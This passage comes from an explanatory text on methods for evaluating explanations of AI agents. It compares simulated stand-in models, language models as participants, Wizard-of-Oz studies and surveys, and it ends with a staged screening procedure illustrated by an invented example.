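Before an end-to-end study, researchers need a working agent, software that computes its explanations, an interface that shows both, and enough pilot testing to make them work together. Fernandes and Sardinha saved some of this effort by reusing Worker networks that another team had trained, but they still had to train their own Manager, which they did for a single kitchen layout. Their result therefore applies to one agent in one kitchen, and repeating the study in another kitchen would take more training and more participants.

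Suitable participants can be hard to find, and every extra comparison needs more of them. Detecting a medium-sized effect takes 64 people per group, so testing six kinds of explanation against a control group takes 448 people. If a cheaper test could rule out four of the six, the study would need only 192. This helps only if the test rules out the right four, and researchers have checked whether cheaper tests do so mostly for classifiers rather than agents.

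### Checking that the information is there

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a screening method called SimEvals. It replaces the participant with a machine learning model, called the stand-in here, and has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a question with a known answer, such as whether the soldier will follow the player across the bridge. They generate many examples, each pairing what a participant would see (the map and an explanation) with the right answer.
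2. They train the stand-in to answer the question from this material, much as participants learn from feedback in a practice session.
3. They measure its accuracy on new examples, then repeat the process with each other kind of explanation and with the map alone.

If the stand-in does no better with a heat map than without one, the heat map probably wouldn't help a person answer this question.

Chen and colleagues compared stand-ins with people on three questions about models that make single predictions. They took the human results for the first question from an earlier experiment by other researchers. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 for each of four kinds of explanation. LIME, SHAP and GAM score how much each input contributed to a prediction, while Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction.

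| Question | Explanation | Stand-in correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Would raising one input raise the prediction? | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Did the training data contain a certain fault? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
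| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

Explanations that helped the stand-in a lot usually helped people a lot too. On the second and third questions, people scored significantly better with the explanations that raised the stand-in's score to about 100% than with the rest. The match on the first question is less certain because the margins of error for the human scores overlap. LIME was the best explanation for the second question but little use for the third, so researchers have to screen explanations for each particular task.

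Chen and colleagues warn against using the stand-in's accuracy to predict human accuracy. On the second question, people's scores varied much more with LIME than with the other explanations, apparently because many worked out how to use it and others never did. In pilots, people struggled with three or more inputs, so the final experiment used only two. Some pilot participants also misread the instructions, which said that a positive score for a piece of furniture's length meant that the length contributed to a high price. They assumed that making the piece longer would raise its price. The stand-in learns only from the examples, without instructions, so its accuracy doesn't reflect such misreadings.

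A stand-in can score well with explanations that would mislead people. If the soldier's messages always said "north" when it was about to go south, the stand-in would learn to reverse them, but a human player would walk the wrong way. The stand-in would also score perfectly if the messages gave away the answer. A high score therefore means little until researchers have checked the explanations for fidelity and leakage.

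A low score is better evidence than a high one, but it can also result from a poor stand-in. When Chen and colleagues tried a different type of model on the second question, it did no better than guessing after 16 examples, whichever explanation it was given, but it reached 99.6% with LIME after 64. Researchers should try more than one type of stand-in, with plenty of examples, before they discard an explanation.

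Workers in these experiments received $2.50 each, or $200 per question, so screening saves little money when the human study is a short online task. It could save much more before a live study with experts, but these experiments do not show that screening predicts the results of such a study.

### Language models as participants

Another approach is to give the experiment's materials to a language model and have it answer as a participant would. The model doesn't have to be trained for each question, and it can fill in rating scales as well as take tests.

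Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one human study with seven language models. The original participants had rated explanations of an app's decisions, predicted new decisions and said how confident they were. The two best models reproduced six of the human study's nine statistical results. All the models did best on the prediction results and worst on the confidence results. Their poor performance on confidence is a serious weakness if researchers want to know whether an explanation makes people overconfident.

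In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran a broader test with 14 models and adapted versions of five human studies. For four, they compared how the models and the people ranked different explanations or conditions. For the fifth, they checked whether the models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes. The average agreement was 0.65, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (perfect agreement).

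This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the studies had only three conditions to rank, and a random order of three conditions would score 0.5 or better half the time. The best evidence comes from a study of how well explanations teach people, where eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, compared with the two or three expected by chance. In a study where people used explanations to improve a classifier, six models reproduced the order exactly, but two of the newest scored −0.5.

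The human order may not be reliable either. In the teaching study, the three groups averaged 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so new participants might well have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues treated the published order as fixed.

A language model with unrealistic scores can still rank two explanations correctly if its errors differ by less than the gap between the human scores. Suppose people score 70% with one explanation and 60% with another, while the model scores 92% and 85%. The model's scores are too high by 22 and 25 points, but these errors differ by only 3 points and the human gap is 10, so the model still ranks the explanations correctly. If people had scored 70% and 69%, the same errors would have reversed the ranking. Simulated participants are therefore most dependable when the two explanations produce very different human scores, which is also when a human study needs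 the fewest people.

Collecting more simulated answers doesn't solve this problem. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses recovered about 93% of the comparisons in a model's own full ranking, but a model can be consistently wrong. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that a model's answers can also depend on the persona it is given, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

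A safer use is to check whether a questionnaire makes sense. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' written reasoning to check whether people are likely to understand a question as the researchers intended. If the simulation is wrong, the researchers may reword a question unnecessarily, but they won't have drawn a false conclusion about an explanation.

Neither of the two tests in explainable AI involved an agent acting over time. A language model also reads the messages without playing the game at the same time, so it is a poor guide to whether they will distract a player.

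### A hidden human as the teammate

A Wizard-of-Oz study uses real participants but avoids building the agent. Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the search and rescue team) used one in 2024 to study how an AI teammate should communicate. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, people preferred a teammate that volunteered information, but too many messages distracted them, especially once they and the teammate had settled into a way of working together. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) also reports that updates and statements of intention significantly improved coordination.

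Designers can learn from these findings that proactive messages are worth building and should become less frequent over time, but not whether an agent will be able to produce good ones. A hidden human can usually be relied on to do what they announce, unlike Fernandes and Sardinha's cooking agent, which people bonded with less when it spoke. The two results are compatible if people like announcements only from a teammate that follows through on them.

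Hidden humans also let researchers separate people's beliefs about a teammate from its abilities. *Two Many Cooks* (2021) proposes having a person play Overcooked 2 in the role of either a human or an AI teammate, so that differences in participants' ratings of the teammate's competence should come from what they believe about it. The person playing the role could still behave differently in the two conditions. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), which studied a travel-booking assistant, guarded against this by not telling the five hired "wizards" who played the assistant which condition each participant was in.

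The 2020 study used humans partly so that its results would still apply as AI improved. That is a good reason when studying how people respond to a capable assistant, but a bad one when studying how they cope with an existing assistant's mistakes.

### Real explanations of imagined robots

Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* took almost the opposite approach, using software-generated explanations but no running agent. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences, which the software can look up. Suppose an agent has fetched its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation contains six facts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it didn't borrow a colleague's card, the contrastive explanation needs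 only two facts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

Winikoff first measured, without participants, how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. Across 1,000 randomly generated agent plans, the contrastive explanations stayed about the same length while the full ones grew to more than ten facts. For the survey, he translated the software's output into English by hand. Participants read descriptions of three situations for the pancake robot and three for the search and rescue drone.

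The 104 people in the analysis gave mixed answers:

- **Preference.** People preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two.
- **Trust.** People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.
- **Belief that the machine acted correctly.** In two situations, people who read full explanations were less likely to believe this than people who read none.
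- **Perceived understanding.** Contrastive explanations scored significantly higher than full ones in only one situation of six (p = .041), which could easily be chance.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* suggests why participants preferred the full explanation in one case. The contrastive version explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People who hadn't expected a toss got an answer to a question they weren't asking. An inexpensive survey was enough to reveal this problem, and letting users name the alternative they have in mind might fix it.

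The trust results are less reliable. Winikoff excluded 27 of the 131 people who had passed the attention checks because their answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. Since the explanations could have affected those answers, the exclusions could have made the groups less comparable. The survey also didn't test actual understanding, so it can't show which explanation would help someone predict what the robot will do or notice a mistake.

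### A staged procedure

These methods work best in sequence, using the cheaper ones first to remove explanations that are unlikely to work. A Wizard-of-Oz study comes before this sequence, while researchers are still deciding what to build. The stages below assume that the agent already exists, so they reduce the number of participants and the amount of interface work needed, but not the cost of training the agent.

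| Stage | What researchers do | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fidelity check | Compare explanations with the agent's decisions, including in unusual states | The explanations are often wrong about the agent |
| 2. Simulated screening | Train stand-ins with and without each explanation | No suitable stand-in gains from the explanation |
| 3. Small survey | Ask people what typical and awkward explanations mean | Most people misread them, even after rewording |
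| 4. Recorded agent | Test people on new episodes, against a placebo group | The results rule out a useful gain |
| 5. Live agent | Measure what people and the agent achieve together | The results rule out a useful gain, or show harm |

According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, most human experiments don't carry out the first stage thoroughly. The third stage can rule out explanations, but the food experiments showed that it can't reliably identify the best one.

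Strict screening can also reject good explanations. If each of the first four stages wrongly rejects 10% of the good explanations it tests, only about 66% (0.9⁴) will reach the live test. A non-significant result alone shouldn't stop the work, especially if the sample is small.

The tests must also suit the explanation's purpose. The arrows in the Overcooked study, for example, could be useful even if players did no better on a later prediction test. For a display like that, researchers could use the recordings to check that people can read it in time, then go straight to the live game.

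Suppose a team wants to help players decide whether to cross the bridge, which is safe only if the soldier follows. It has four candidate explanations: a heat map, reward bars, a sentence from a causal graph and a sentence from a decision tree. All the results here are invented.

The causal graph's equations predict the soldier's choice in only 58% of test states, so the team drops the causal graph's sentence. A stand-in given only the map correctly predicts whether the soldier will follow in 70% of cases. Adding one explanation to the map raises this to 71% for the heat map, 88% for the reward bars and 86% for the decision tree's sentence. A second type of stand-in gives similar results, and the team drops the heat map.

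In a survey of 20 people, 13 misread a tall bar marked "farmers" as meaning that many farmers are nearby. New labels don't help, so the team replaces the bars with a sentence, which 18 of the 20 understand. The team then shows recordings to two groups of 64 people. Those who have read the real sentences correctly predict what the soldier will do in 74% of new episodes, compared with 64% for those who have read placebo sentences.

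In the live game, however, players who see the sentence harvest no more than players who don't, and the margin of error is small enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. According to the logs, half the messages appeared after the player had stepped onto the bridge. With only the live study, the team might have blamed the wording or the decision tree. Both passed the earlier tests, so the team has good reason to fix the timing first.
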